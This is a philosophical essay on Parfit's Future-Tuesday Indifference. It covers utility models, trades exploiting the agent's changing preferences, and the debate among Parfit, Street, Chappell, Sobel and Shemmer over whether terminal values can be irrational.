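In the original version of the case, in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. During each Tuesday, he cares about what is happening to him in the normal way. On a Friday he will choose a very painful operation on the coming Tuesday over a much milder one on the Wednesday, and when Tuesday comes he will want to get out of it. Parfit called this attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

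People sometimes have good reasons for choosing the worse of two pains. Parfit mentioned doing penance, toughening oneself, strengthening one's will, and believing that suffering brings wisdom. The man in his example has none of these reasons. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. No further belief explains his indifference, which Parfit called "a bare fact".

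Parfit described a slightly different choice in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (Cogito, 1995). The man can have a mild pain on either Monday or Wednesday, or great agony on Tuesday, and he chooses the agony. He can't be trying to postpone his pain, because he could have waited for the mild one on Wednesday. He also can't be trying to get it over with, because he could have had the mild one on Monday.

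He also knows that he will regret his choice. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell, 2021) adds that he cares about neither the agony nor the regret. This must mean regret felt on the Tuesday, because he would take into account any misery that lasted into Wednesday.

A second agent, Petra, has permanent Tuesday indifference, which means she gives Tuesday's experiences no weight at any time, even while she is having them. Pain hurts her as much on a Tuesday as on a Friday, but on a Tuesday she won't give up anything she values to make it stop. She would still take her hand off a hot stove on a Tuesday, because the burn would hurt on Wednesday. But she would have a tooth drilled that day without an anaesthetic to save a little money for the weekend, provided the pain was gone by midnight. She would also save her chocolate for other days, because she gives no weight to enjoying it on a Tuesday.

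Both of them differ from a man who feels nothing on Tuesdays, perhaps because a doctor anaesthetises him for the day. He would also book his operations for Tuesdays, but only because they wouldn't hurt. Parfit ruled out this reading by saying that the Tuesday operation will be much more painful and that the man knows it.

### Their utility functions

Parfit's man and Petra care only about how their days feel, so we can write their utilities as sums of daily experience. Let *e*(*t*) be a number for how day *t* feels, positive if the day is pleasant and negative if it is painful. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls a list of these numbers for successive days a time stream. For simplicity, he assumes that pleasure doesn't vary within a day.

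Petra's utility function is

*U*(Petra) = Σ *e*(*t*), summed over every day *t* that is not a Tuesday.

The man's utility function on day *d* is

*U*(man, *d*) = Σ *e*(*t*), summed over day *d* itself and every later day *t* that is not a Tuesday.

The man's formula depends on the day on which he is choosing, so he has a different utility function for each day, while Petra has a single one all her life. From Wednesday to Monday they rank their options the same way, since past days are the same in every option and don't affect Petra's choice. On a Tuesday they can disagree, because only he counts that day's experience.

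The weights come from Parfit's description. The man cares equally about all future days except Tuesdays, so each non-Tuesday gets a weight of 1. Future Tuesdays must get a weight of exactly zero, because he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. If he gave Tuesdays even a hundredth of the normal weight, a Tuesday pain of 200 would matter more to him than a Wednesday pain of 1.

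The anaesthetised man can add up all his days like any other hedonist, without a special formula, because he feels nothing on Tuesdays and so they contribute nothing to the total.

### Trading with Parfit's man and with Petra

On Monday, Parfit's man expects a pain of 1 on Wednesday. A dealer makes him two offers.

1. On Monday, the dealer offers to replace the Wednesday pain with a pain of 100 on Tuesday. The fee is a slight discomfort of 0.1 on Thursday. If the man refuses, his utility by Monday's reckoning is −1. If he accepts, it is −0.1, because Tuesday's pain counts for nothing. He accepts.
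2. On Tuesday morning, before the pain starts, the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for another 0.1 on Thursday. Today's pain now counts in full. Refusing would give the man −100.1, and accepting gives him −1.2. He accepts.

He ends up with the Wednesday pain he had at the start, plus a discomfort of 0.2 on Thursday.

| Result | The man on Monday | The man on Tuesday | Petra on any day |
|---|---|---|---|
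| No trades: pain of 1 on Wednesday | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| First trade only: pain of 100 on Tuesday, 0.1 on Thursday | −0.1 | −100.1 | −0.1 |
| Both trades: pain of 1 on Wednesday, 0.2 on Thursday | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, the man would rather have made neither trade than both. Petra also accepts the first offer, but she refuses the second because it would take her from −0.1 to −1.2. The dealer cannot lead her back to where she started, because her ranking is the same on both days. By ordinary standards she ends up much worse off than the man, since she spends Tuesday in agony and he loses only 0.2, but she gets what she prefers.

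The man can protect himself from this pair of offers by thinking ahead. If he knows on Monday that he will accept the second offer, he knows that accepting the first will leave him with −1.2. Refusing the first leaves him with −1, so he refuses it.

Foresight doesn't always protect him, for the same reason that it didn't protect Ruth, who paid a dealer to keep a painting she already owned. Suppose the man has already booked a pain of 100 for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he will be free to exchange it for a pain of 1 on Wednesday. On Monday he foresees that he will make the exchange, which by his Monday preferences would leave him worse off by 1. The dealer offers to make the booking irrevocable in return for a discomfort of 0.1 on Thursday. The man accepts, and then has both the agony on Tuesday and the discomfort on Thursday. If he had refused the offer and then left the booking alone, he would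 have had only the agony, which he would prefer on any day before Thursday. But to do that, he would have to go through with the agony on Tuesday when he could easily escape it.

According to Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street described an agent like this as effectively at war with himself. On other days he plots to make himself suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. Chappell thought this complicated the example, because it is almost as if a new agent takes over the body each Tuesday. We may then have a moral objection to what the man does on Monday, because he seems to be imposing suffering on somebody against that person's will. But the example was supposed to be about a man who affects only himself. Petra's case avoids this complication because she has the same preferences all week.

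### Whether Petra is consistent

Petra's preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory if she ranks gambles by the expected value of her sum:

- **Completeness:** her formula gives every possible life a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.
- **Transitivity:** she ranks lives in the order of their numbers, and numbers can't form a cycle.
- **Continuity:** take no pain, a pain of 1 and a pain of 100, all on a Wednesday. A 99 per cent chance of no pain and a 1 per cent chance of the pain of 100 have an expected utility of −1, so she is indifferent between this gamble and the pain of 1 for certain. In general, if she prefers A to B and B to C, the chance of A that makes the gamble exactly as good as B is (*U*(B) − *U*(C)) / (*U*(A) − *U*(C)).
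- **Independence:** suppose she has a chance *p* of getting A or B, and otherwise gets C. The value of C cancels out, so the gamble with A beats the gamble with B by *p* × (*U*(A) − *U*(B)), which is positive whenever she prefers A to B.

None of these steps depends on which days she leaves out. They would work equally well if she ignored every day except her birthday.

Schwarz discusses two further conditions sometimes placed on preferences over time. One is strong separability, which means that when two time streams differ only on certain days, an agent's ranking of them doesn't depend on what happens on the days they share. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences over at least three attributes, such as the pleasures of different days, can be represented by adding up a value for each attribute if and only if the preferences are strongly separable. (Schwarz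 leaves aside a technical condition for very large sets of options.) Petra's utility is a sum of this kind, so her preferences are strongly separable too.

She fails the other condition, stationarity. An agent's preferences are stationary if she ranks two streams the same way when both start a day later and the same experience comes before each. On a Monday, Petra prefers a stream with a pain of 100 on Tuesday to one with a pain of 1 on Wednesday. If both streams start a day later, the pain of 100 falls on Wednesday and the pain of 1 on Thursday, and she prefers the second stream.

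The usual argument that violating stationarity is a defect doesn't apply to Petra. Schwarz explains that people defend stationarity because it seems to protect an agent from disagreeing with her future self. Someone might prefer 10 units of pleasure today to 11 tomorrow, but prefer 11 units in five days to 10 in four. If she keeps the same attitudes towards today and tomorrow, then in four days she will want to take the 10 units, contrary to what she wants now. Her preferences depend on how far away each pleasure is, and that distance changes as time passes. Petra's exception depends on the date instead, so although she isn't stationary, she always agrees with her future self about which life is better, unlike Parfit's man.

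In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) quoted Parfit's description and wrote that such an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality, even if he fell short of some fuller standard of reason. The trades give a critic some grounds to doubt that Parfit's man is impeccably rational in this sense, since he predictably undoes his own plans, but no grounds to doubt it of Petra.

### Which hours count as Tuesday

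Both formulas assume that we know which hours belong to a Tuesday. Suppose a surgeon operates on Petra from 11.30 on Monday night until 12.30 on Tuesday morning. She gives full weight to the first half hour and none to the second, so she would pay the surgeon to start late. Her preference is strange but definite once we decide which time zone's midnight counts.

Petra might, for example, go by the local date wherever she is. Hawaii and the Line Islands of Kiribati, which lie far to its south, show the same time on their clocks but are a day apart because the International Date Line bends around Kiribati. If Petra had a toothache in Honolulu on a Monday, she could make it stop counting by flying to the Line Islands, where it was already Tuesday, even though the tooth would hurt just as much. A government could also change which days she has. In 2011 Samoa moved to the other side of the date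 line and skipped Friday 30 December, and another country might one day skip a Tuesday.

She might instead define Tuesday as the 24 hours between two midnights in Greenwich, so that neither travel nor legislation could change which hours counted. Or she might give no weight to experiences on any day that she believed at the time to be a Tuesday. She would then have a motive to get somebody to deceive her into thinking it was Tuesday before a painful operation.

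All three versions can satisfy the axioms, but they lead to different choices. The third is furthest from Parfit's example, because the man in it makes an exception for the day itself, whatever day he will then believe it is. The Greenwich version is the simplest way to keep the example only about time.

### Street's Indy and Chappell's reply

Petra is indifferent to her pain even while she is in it, which may make us wonder whether she is really suffering. Street used this thought in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, to defend an agent she called Indy. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history. During certain periods, which happen to coincide with Tuesdays, he feels detached from any pain, like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain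 of hot coals. He has the same attitude to these pains when he anticipates or remembers them, so on a Friday he would choose the worse operation on the Tuesday. Street argued that once we imagine such a person in vivid detail, he no longer seems so obviously irrational.

Chappell replied that Street had changed the experience as well as the attitude. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he could notice one day that he had stopped caring about his pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His detachment would come before any belief about the day. Pain therefore feels different to him on Tuesdays, and he may prefer Tuesday operations for that reason. Many people would rather have their pains at times when they won't suffer from them, and that preference isn't arbitrary.

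How much this separates Indy from Petra depends on what makes pain bad. *Passé Pains* contrasts two answers. On the Felt-Quality Answer, pains are bad for us because of how they feel. On the Attitude Answer, they are bad for us when and because we dislike them or want them not to be occurring. If the Attitude Answer is correct, Indy's Tuesday pains aren't bad for him, and an ordinary hedonist with his constitution would book the same operations. If the Felt-Quality Answer is correct, it matters whether detachment changes how the pain feels. Chappell assumed that it does. A defender of Street could say that Indy feels the same pain he would feel on a Friday but doesn't mind it. On the Felt-Quality Answer, his Tuesday pains would then be as bad as any others, and his indifference to them would need some other defence.

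Chappell tried to remove the difficulty with a purer version of the example, in which the agent has the same psychology every day of the week and has preferences that refer to Tuesday as such. Unlike Indy, this agent has to think it is Tuesday before the day affects him, so if he wrongly believes it is not Tuesday, his pain will be as agonising as on any other day.

To test whether someone really has this attitude, Chappell offered a choice involving an experience machine, an imaginary device that can give a person any experience from the inside:

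1. We wait until Tuesday, and the machine gives the agent the total experience of intense suffering. It may brainwash him into thinking that it is Wednesday, or use some other method to prevent him from distancing himself from the pain.
2. We wait until Wednesday, and the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If the intense suffering is 100 and the moderate suffering is 10, an agent who is truly indifferent to Tuesdays counts the intense suffering on Tuesday as 0 and the moderate suffering as −10, so he chooses the intense suffering. This is true of Petra, and of Parfit's man if he chooses before the Tuesday. But if Petra disregarded suffering only on days she believed at the time were Tuesdays, she might choose the moderate suffering, because she would believe it was Wednesday during the intense suffering.

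Chappell thought the choice created a dilemma for Street. If Indy picks the moderate suffering, he is sensible, but then he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, only used to not suffering on them. If he picks the intense suffering, he is indifferent to it, but he loses the detachment that made him seem reasonable. Chappell concluded that the genuine attitude seems as irrational as ever. The machine example doesn't prove this, since someone who saw nothing irrational in Petra could accept the first option without embarrassment. But it means a defender of the attitude can't rely on the thought that Tuesday's pain isn't so bad.

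The Attitude Answer still causes a problem for Petra on an ordinary Tuesday, when nobody has deceived her about the date. If pain is bad only because we mind it, and she gives hers no weight, perhaps she isn't suffering. We can avoid this conclusion by distinguishing minding a pain from letting it affect one's choices. A patient may hate every minute of her physiotherapy and still treat the pain as irrelevant to whether she carries on. Petra has to be like this every Tuesday, minding the pain as much as anyone would but never counting it when she decides what to do. If pain by its nature always has some influence on what people choose, Petra is impossible as described, and only cases of deception like Chappell's are left.

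### Whether Parfit's man would rewrite his own values

If Parfit's man could decide today what he will care about from tomorrow on, he would have no reason to get rid of his odd exception for Tuesdays, even though it causes him so much trouble.

In the first pair of trades again, it is Monday, and the man has accepted the first offer and expects the dealer to return on Tuesday. He can stay as he is, become an ordinary hedonist who counts every day, or become like Petra. If he stays as he is or becomes an ordinary hedonist, he will reverse the exchange on Tuesday, for a total of −1.2 by his Monday values. If he becomes like Petra, he will leave it alone, for a total of −0.1, so on Monday he prefers to become like Petra. Ordinary hedonism would also make matters worse in later weeks, because he would give up comforts on other days to spare himself pain on Tuesdays.

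Bostrom argued that agents usually have an instrumental reason to stop anyone from altering their final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. For most agents, this is a reason to leave their values alone. But Parfit's man will start caring about Tuesday's pain at midnight if he does nothing. To keep the values he has on Monday, he has to change what he will care about on Tuesday.

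Bostrom also listed situations in which an agent might deliberately change its goals. One is when others need to be able to trust it. Suppose a clinic gives a discount to patients who are certain to keep their appointments. The man can't credibly promise on Monday to turn up for a painful operation on Tuesday, but he could if he became like Petra. Another is when an agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone moved by compassion. If the man wanted for its own sake to be someone who treats all his days alike, he would have a reason to become an ordinary hedonist, but Parfit doesn't describe him as having that wish.

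On a Tuesday, though, he cares about his pain that day, so he won't become like Petra at once if he has an operation to escape that afternoon. He still doesn't care about the Tuesdays to come, and he can foresee that next Tuesday he will accept pain on the Wednesday to avoid pain that day. He would therefore arrange for the change to take effect at midnight.

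## Parfit's argument that a terminal value can be irrational

Parfit used the man with Future-Tuesday Indifference as a counterexample to subjectivism about reasons. Petra is a better test, because her preferences never change. With her in his place, the argument runs as follows:

1. If subjectivism is true, an agent who is consistent, knows the relevant facts and gives no weight to pain on Tuesdays is not irrational.
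2. That agent is irrational.
3. So subjectivism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a subjectivist has to reject one of them. Premise 1 combines the subjectivist claim that reasons come from desires with Parfit's view that reasons and rationality coincide for people who know the relevant facts. Petra knows that Tuesday's drilling will hurt. If her reasons all come from her desires, and no desire of hers counts against the pain, she overlooks no reason when she declines the anaesthetic.

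Premise 2 is compatible with rational self-sacrifice. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined choosing a painful death to save several other people. The rest of his life would have been well worth living, and he would have felt no remorse if he had refused. He thought this choice could be rational even though it was worse for him. Petra also does what is worse for her, but she accepts a pain of 100 only to escape a pain of 1.

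### Why the day should make no difference

Parfit summed up his case in the sentence "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." To show that Petra has no reason for her preference, he needs something like this:

- People have reason to avoid a pain because of what it is like to be in it.
- Being in pain on a Tuesday is just like being in the same pain on a Wednesday.
- So the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less.

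This is more than an intuition about Petra, because it identifies the fact she ignores and can be applied to other cases. The man anaesthetised on Tuesdays makes no mistake, since his Tuesdays do feel different. Someone who ignored any pain he felt in an even-numbered room would be making Petra's mistake. But the argument starts from a claim about reasons that subjectivists deny, so it can persuade only people who already find that claim plausible.

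Michael Smith argued, in an exchange with Parfit, that people with Future-Tuesday Indifference draw an arbitrary distinction, which makes their desires less coherent and unified than other people's. A subjectivist could accept this, because coherence is a procedural norm. Parfit replied that a preference is arbitrary only when no fact about the things compared gives us a reason for it (quoted at length in Sobel 2011, *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*). Most people prefer the less painful of two ordeals. To call Petra's preference arbitrary but not theirs, we have to say that a pain's date gives us no reason to care about it less, while its being milder does. Subjectivists can accept the claim about the date but not the one about mildness, because they think that no fact gives anyone a reason apart from that person's desires.

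Chappell shows in another way that consistency isn't enough. Suppose Petra stopped making an exception for Tuesdays by becoming indifferent to agony on every future day. She would then treat like cases alike, but her attitude would be even worse. If so, a rule against arbitrary distinctions can't fully explain what was wrong with her original attitude.

Parfit's account of pain complicates the phrase "what it is like". He did not think that a sensation gives people reason to dislike it. Someone who loves the taste of coriander, for example, isn't missing a reason to hate it. On his view, the bad thing about being in pain is having a sensation one dislikes. The argument therefore depends on Petra disliking Tuesday's sensation as much as she would on any other day. This is true of Petra, who minds her Tuesday pains even though she never acts on them.

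### The agony argument

In *On What Matters*, Parfit gave a simpler case that doesn't involve the calendar. A man knows that some future event would put him in agony for a time. Even after ideal deliberation, he has no desire to avoid it. The argument is then:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid, and to try to avoid, all future agony.
2. If subjectivism is true, this man has no such reason, because avoiding the agony would serve none of his present desires.
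3. So subjectivism is false.

Chappell argues that masochists, who get pleasure from some pain, are not counterexamples to premise 1, because they can weigh their reason to seek the pleasure against their reason to avoid the pain. To keep the argument simple, he uses "agony" to mean a state that a person experiences as entirely negative.

Philosophers had long made a similar objection about morality, that subjectivists can't explain why a person who cares nothing for others has a reason to treat them well. Many subjectivists accepted that such a person might have no such reason. Sobel thinks they would find it much harder to say that a person might have no reason to avoid agony, because reasons to avoid agony are more obvious and more widely accepted.

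Someone might object that such a man couldn't exist, because a state isn't agony unless the person in it strongly wants it to stop. Parfit accepted that the man will have this desire during the agony, but pointed out that he may not have it beforehand. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote of pain that is foreseen but not "fore felt". A vivid impression of what the agony will be like would probably make most people care about it now. Sobel grants that such an impression might not have this effect on every possible agent, so subjectivists can't rely on it.

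Chappell finds two objections in the argument. The first is that subjectivism implies the man has no reason to try to avoid his future agony, and the second is that it implies he has no reason to want to avoid it. Chappell thinks the second objection is a problem for subjectivists even when people have normal desires. A rule such as "if you want X, do Y" transfers the value of an end to the means, and he compares a theory with only such rules to an irrigation system with no water. A subjectivist can answer that a person's wanting something is what makes it worth pursuing for that person.

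In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), a post on his blog, Chappell noted that the agony argument also counts against nihilists, who think that nobody has a reason to do anything. He found it persuasive but more ambitious than it needed to be. A more modest argument would look at the reasons subjectivists say people do have, for instance when a man wonders whether to torture a puppy. We can put Petra's case the same way. A subjectivist of the kind Parfit had in mind must say that her desires give her a positive reason to choose Tuesday's pain of 100 over Wednesday's pain of 1, which even a nihilist can reject.

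### Subjectivists on future desires

Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, uses "currentism" for the view that only a person's present desires give her non-instrumental reasons. His example of the problem is a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. The mountaineer knows that he may fall and be disabled, and that he would then curse his young self for the rest of his life, but he doesn't care. Currentists, among whom Shemmer counts Street, conclude that this possible future gives him no reason to be careful unless it bears on something he wants now. They would say the same about future agony, and so reject premise 1 of the agony argument.

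Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, and argues that subjectivists can explain why. His explanation has four steps:

1. A person in agony intensely dislikes what she is feeling.
2. Subjectivists can count this dislike as a source of reasons, so she will then have a reason to make the agony stop.
3. If someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. Sobel calls this the Reasons Transfer Principle.
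4. So she has a reason now to prevent the agony.

Parfit objected to the second step because he thought likes and dislikes are not desires. He argued that people can want things that haven't happened yet but can only like or dislike what they are feeling at the time, and that dislikes, unlike desires, can't be fulfilled. Sobel replied that these contrasts separate dislikes from some desires but don't show that dislikes aren't a kind of desire. He also thought subjectivists have good grounds to trust dislikes. Subjectivists usually give authority to desires only when the person is well informed about what she wants, and people are seldom better informed about anything than about a sensation they are having, such as a taste. In *Pain for Objectivists* (2005), written before *On What Matters* appeared, Sobel examined attempts by Parfit and T. M. Scanlon to explain reasons of taste without appealing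 to desire, and concluded that nobody yet had a plausible way to do so.

Parfit also denied that subjectivists could use the Reasons Transfer Principle, because he thought they were entitled only to procedural requirements. But the principle only requires people to take account of whatever they will care about later, and leaves open what that should be. Sobel compared it to the requirement that preferences be transitive, which most people regard as procedural even though it rules out some results of deliberation.

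If Sobel is right, a subjectivist can criticise Parfit's Tuesday man. On Monday, the man knows that when Tuesday comes, he will want to escape his pain. That gives him a reason on Monday not to accept a pain of 100 on Tuesday to avoid a pain of 1 on Wednesday.

The principle is harder to apply to Petra, because when Tuesday comes she will dislike the pain but won't want to change her plans. On what Sobel calls "pro-attitude" subjectivism, any favourable or unfavourable attitude can give a person reasons, including likes and dislikes that don't move her to act. Petra's dislike then gives her a reason on Tuesday to stop the pain, and the principle gives her a reason on Monday to prevent it. On "motivational" subjectivism, only attitudes that move people to act count, so she seems to have no reason on either day. Premise 1 of the Tuesday argument therefore looks true of motivational subjectivists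 but doubtful for Sobel, who can say that Petra is ignoring a reason her own dislike gives her.

Shemmer, a currentist, raises several problems for the Reasons Transfer Principle. Sobel had defended it by saying that people who follow it will serve their own concerns. Shemmer points out that this assumes what Sobel needs to show, that future concerns already count in deciding what to do today. Sobel also argued that a person is a single being who exists over time, so it isn't arbitrary to count the concerns she has at every stage. Shemmer replies that his birthday ten years from now is *his*, but that doesn't mean he should celebrate it today. He also imagines knowing that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He doesn't condemn that life, but he doesn't see its attraction either, and it seems odd that he should have to start working towards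 it now.

Shemmer proposes instead that future reasons only sometimes have authority now. People often misjudge what they presently care about, so they can have good reason to adopt fairly stable policies towards their future concerns instead of following whatever they seem to care about at the moment. How stable those policies should be varies from person to person. This view explains why prudence makes sense for most people, but accepting it means giving up Parfit's claim that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.

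Chappell thinks a problem would remain even if the Reasons Transfer Principle were true. Subjectivists hold that a future desire gives a person reasons because she will have it, whatever the desire is for. On their view, a desire to be in agony without enjoying it in any way, or to count blades of grass like a robot, would give her reasons as good as those from an equally strong desire to avoid agony. Many people would say that the desire to avoid agony is warranted and the desire to suffer it isn't.

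Parfit might refuse to call Sobel's view subjectivist. Sobel anticipated this and advised subjectivists to give up the label, if necessary, and keep the view. They could still hold that all reasons ultimately come from people happening to favour some things over others, with no prior reason to do so. The agony argument gives no grounds for rejecting this claim, because the reason to avoid agony is tied to an attitude that the sufferer will have. To refute the claim, Parfit would need a case in which someone has a reason that isn't tied to anything she ever cares about.

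### Street's coherent eccentrics

Street rejected the claim that a Tuesday-indifferent agent must be irrational. She considered eccentrics who are "ideally coherent", meaning they have no false beliefs relevant to their values, have thought through the consequences of those values, and have found no conflict among them. Her examples include Indy, a Caligula who delights in tormenting others, a man devoted to counting blades of grass, and another devoted to clasping his hands. Each could reflect indefinitely without finding a reason to change. Street concluded that such people are possible and make no mistake by their own standards.

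She also thought they could not be mistaken by any other standard. According to her theory, constructivism, what a person has reason to do depends on which of their judgements about reasons would survive scrutiny from their own point of view. The grass-counter's judgements would survive, so he has most reason to count grass. A consistent constructivist has to say something similar about Caligula.

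Parfit was a moral realist who thought that some moral claims, and some claims about reasons, are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. But realists can accept that Street's eccentrics are possible. In *Knowing What Matters*, a reply to sceptics about Parfit's view, Chappell (2012) accepts that there could be aliens who sincerely think that pain is good in itself, and agents who think that pain matters on every day except Tuesday. They could hold these views without contradiction and find ours bizarre.

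So both sides can agree that Caligula makes no mistake by his own standards, but they disagree about whether he is still mistaken. Chappell compares him to a "counter-inductivist", who takes the fact that the sun has always risen as evidence that it won't rise tomorrow. When the sun does rise, he can count his failed prediction as further evidence that the next one will succeed, so we can't change his mind by appealing to past experience. Yet few people conclude that his method is as good as ours. If someone can be hopelessly wrong about evidence without being able to discover it, Street needs a further argument that this can't happen with values.

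Chappell also argues that constructivism undermines itself. A person might judge that she ought to torture others for no purpose, and her judgement might survive scrutiny from her own point of view. Constructivism then implies that she ought to do it. But many realists believe that they shouldn't torture anyone even if they were in her position. If their belief also survives scrutiny, constructivism implies that it is true, and so contradicts itself.

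To avoid this contradiction, constructivists would have to show that the realists' belief fails under scrutiny from every possible point of view. Chappell reports that Street accepted this burden, which is heavy because realism doesn't look incoherent. William Fitzpatrick suggested to Chappell that constructivists could instead limit their theory to people's judgements about their own actual circumstances. That would remove the contradiction, but the theory would no longer explain what makes claims about other circumstances true.

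### The normative lottery

Even if realists are right that there are independent facts about what is worth wanting, they may be unable to know them. Street's argument for this starts from two claims that Chappell accepts. The first is that many different systems of values are internally coherent. The second is that our beliefs about value have a natural explanation in evolution, psychology or culture, and that facts about value do not cause them. On a realist view, then, it seems that natural causes could have led people to the right system only by luck.

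Street compared the realist to someone who has bought a ticket in the New York Lottery and insists, before hearing the result, that she has won. Given the odds, Street wrote, "we should conclude that in all probability we didn't win". On this argument, if there are independent truths about value, we are probably as bad at recognising them as Caligula and the grass-counter. A realist would then have no good grounds for thinking that Petra is irrational.

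Parfit answered that Street was asking for something impossible. He imagined a despot who demands proof that a clock is right, but forbids anyone to assume anything about the correct time. Nobody could meet this demand, but that wouldn't show the clock was wrong. Likewise, we can't check whether our beliefs about value are reliable without relying on some beliefs about value.

Chappell's main objection is to treating every coherent system of values as equally likely to be true. If there were a million such systems, all equally likely, anyone who picked one would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right. We give every ticket in a real lottery the same odds because we know that a chance process picks the winner, but no such process decided whether pain is bad. Chappell finds it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad in itself than that it is good in itself, and he sees nothing in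 Street's argument that should make him treat the two as equally likely.

Street might reply that the realist *ought* to spread her confidence evenly, whatever she finds plausible. Chappell says this reply would assume an independent truth about what people ought to believe, and an argument against realism can't be sound if it depends on realism. That seems too hasty, because Street could assume realism for the sake of argument and then show that it leads realists to scepticism. But she would still need to show that realists are committed to giving all systems equal odds, and Chappell has explained why they aren't.

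Street also complained that a realist who is asked how she came to be right merely repeats her view. We can explain in general terms how people perceive tables and chairs, because physical objects affect our senses. But the realist can say only that evolution made people care about each other, that caring about each other is good, and that evolution therefore put them on the right track. Chappell admits that this explanation relies on the values in question but denies that this makes it worthless. He notes that we also can't defend our ways of learning from experience without relying on them.

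Chappell is less worried than Parfit about evolution in particular. Parfit tried to show that evolution doesn't explain most of our beliefs about reasons, whereas Chappell thinks that if evolution didn't produce them, some other natural cause did, and it is unclear why that should be any better. Berker (2014) also responds to Street, arguing in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that even if evolution has deeply influenced our judgements about value, we can infer very little from this about what ultimately makes such judgements true.

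### Chappell's fitting psychology

Realists still have to say how anyone could know facts that have no effects. Chappell sketches an answer using the idea of a *fitting* psychology, which he also calls a substantively rational one. A person has a fitting psychology if she is disposed to respond to things in the ways that the facts about reasons call for:

- If one fact would be a reason to believe another, then when the first appears to be true she is inclined to believe the second.
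- If an outcome is desirable for its own sake, she desires it for its own sake.

Such a person might learn from experience in the normal way, draw valid inferences and provisionally accept that pain is bad. Chappell holds that her conclusions are justified and can count as knowledge if they are true. If Tuesday's pain is worth avoiding, Petra lacks a fitting psychology, however carefully she reasons.

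The proposal resembles *reliabilism*, the theory that a true belief is knowledge if the person formed it by a reliable method, whether or not she can prove that the method is reliable. But Chappell doesn't want justification to depend on a person's surroundings. A brain in a vat that a computer feeds false experiences exactly like yours would have unreliable methods of forming beliefs, but it seems just as justified as you are in trusting its senses. Chappell therefore asks how reliable a person's psychology would be on average across possible worlds, with each world weighted by how likely it is before any evidence comes in. He admits that objective probabilities of this kind are controversial.

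A fitting psychology also involves understanding why something is wrong. Someone who understands what makes slavery wrong can recognise the same wrong in an unfamiliar form, and can tell when a case that looks similar is different. A man who automatically repeated that slavery is wrong, with no idea why, would probably lack moral knowledge, even though what he said was correct.

Chappell uses this account to separate two kinds of luck. If a person guesses the answer to a question and happens to be right, her luck counts against her claim to know it. But if she was lucky to become competent at all, say because she narrowly escaped being raised by a cult of counter-inductivists, that luck doesn't make her any less competent now. Chappell thinks the proper response to having had this second kind of luck is "Thank goodness", and that it is the only kind realists need.

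In the comments on *moral lottery* (2011), an earlier version of the argument on Chappell's blog, a reader called Nick objected that the word "fitting" adds very little to the account. If we replace it with a letter, he argued, we are left with only the claim that some psychologies have a property F and that people who have F make justified judgements about value, which doesn't explain how such knowledge is possible. Another reader, Miles, asked how anyone could refute his claim to have a fitting psychology. Chappell answered that he didn't think there was a neutral test.

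Without a neutral test, the account gives Parfit's argument only limited support. If Petra read *Knowing What Matters*, she could agree with all of it and add that *her* psychology is the fitting one. Chappell has shown that someone who already thinks Petra irrational can go on thinking so without being unreasonable by their own standards. He hasn't given Street, or anyone else who doubts premise 2, a new reason to accept it, and he doesn't claim to.

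### Whether "irrational" is the right word

Some people who dislike Petra's attitude would still rather not call it irrational. They may prefer to call it strange or bad.

Parfit meant that ignoring pain on Tuesdays is a mistake, not just that it is strange. If everybody did it, nobody would find it strange, but he would still have thought that they were all mistaken.

Calling her value "bad" leaves a question open. Does the badness of Tuesday's pain count in favour of Petra's caring about it, even if she has no desire that it would serve? Someone who says yes has accepted an objective reason to have one terminal value and not another, which is most of what Parfit wanted to establish. Someone who says no disagrees with Parfit about reasons, and would still disagree with him if they both stopped using the word "irrational". Three possible views of Petra show how the two issues can separate:

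| View | Has Petra a reason to care about Tuesday's pain? | Is she irrational? |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's view | Yes, whatever she wants | Yes |
| Objectivism, with "irrational" kept for incoherence | Yes, whatever she wants | No |
| Street's view, if Petra is ideally coherent | No | No |

The first two views differ only in how they use a word, while the last two use it in the same way and disagree about what Petra has reason to do.

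The meaning of "irrational" does matter within Parfit's argument, because it must be the same in both premises. If it means procedurally irrational, premise 2 is false, since Petra weighs her evidence properly and has consistent preferences. If it means substantively irrational, premise 1 is plausible for subjectivists who count only motivating desires, and premise 2 is the claim that Petra fails to respond to a reason she has. The argument is then valid, but premise 2 is very close to a direct denial of subjectivism. That doesn't make the argument bad, since people may be more confident that agony is worth avoiding on a Tuesday than of any theory about where reasons come from. But it will do little to persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with Petra, like Marcel D in the forum thread.

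An objectivist can therefore say, without contradiction, that Petra is procedurally faultless in how she gets from her evidence and values to her choices, but substantively irrational in holding one of those values. Similarly, an argument can be valid but have a false premise. Chappell allows for the same combination in his discussion of the lottery. A player who is sure that a particular ticket will win might have coherent beliefs, but we could still think him irrational for starting out with such confidence in that number.

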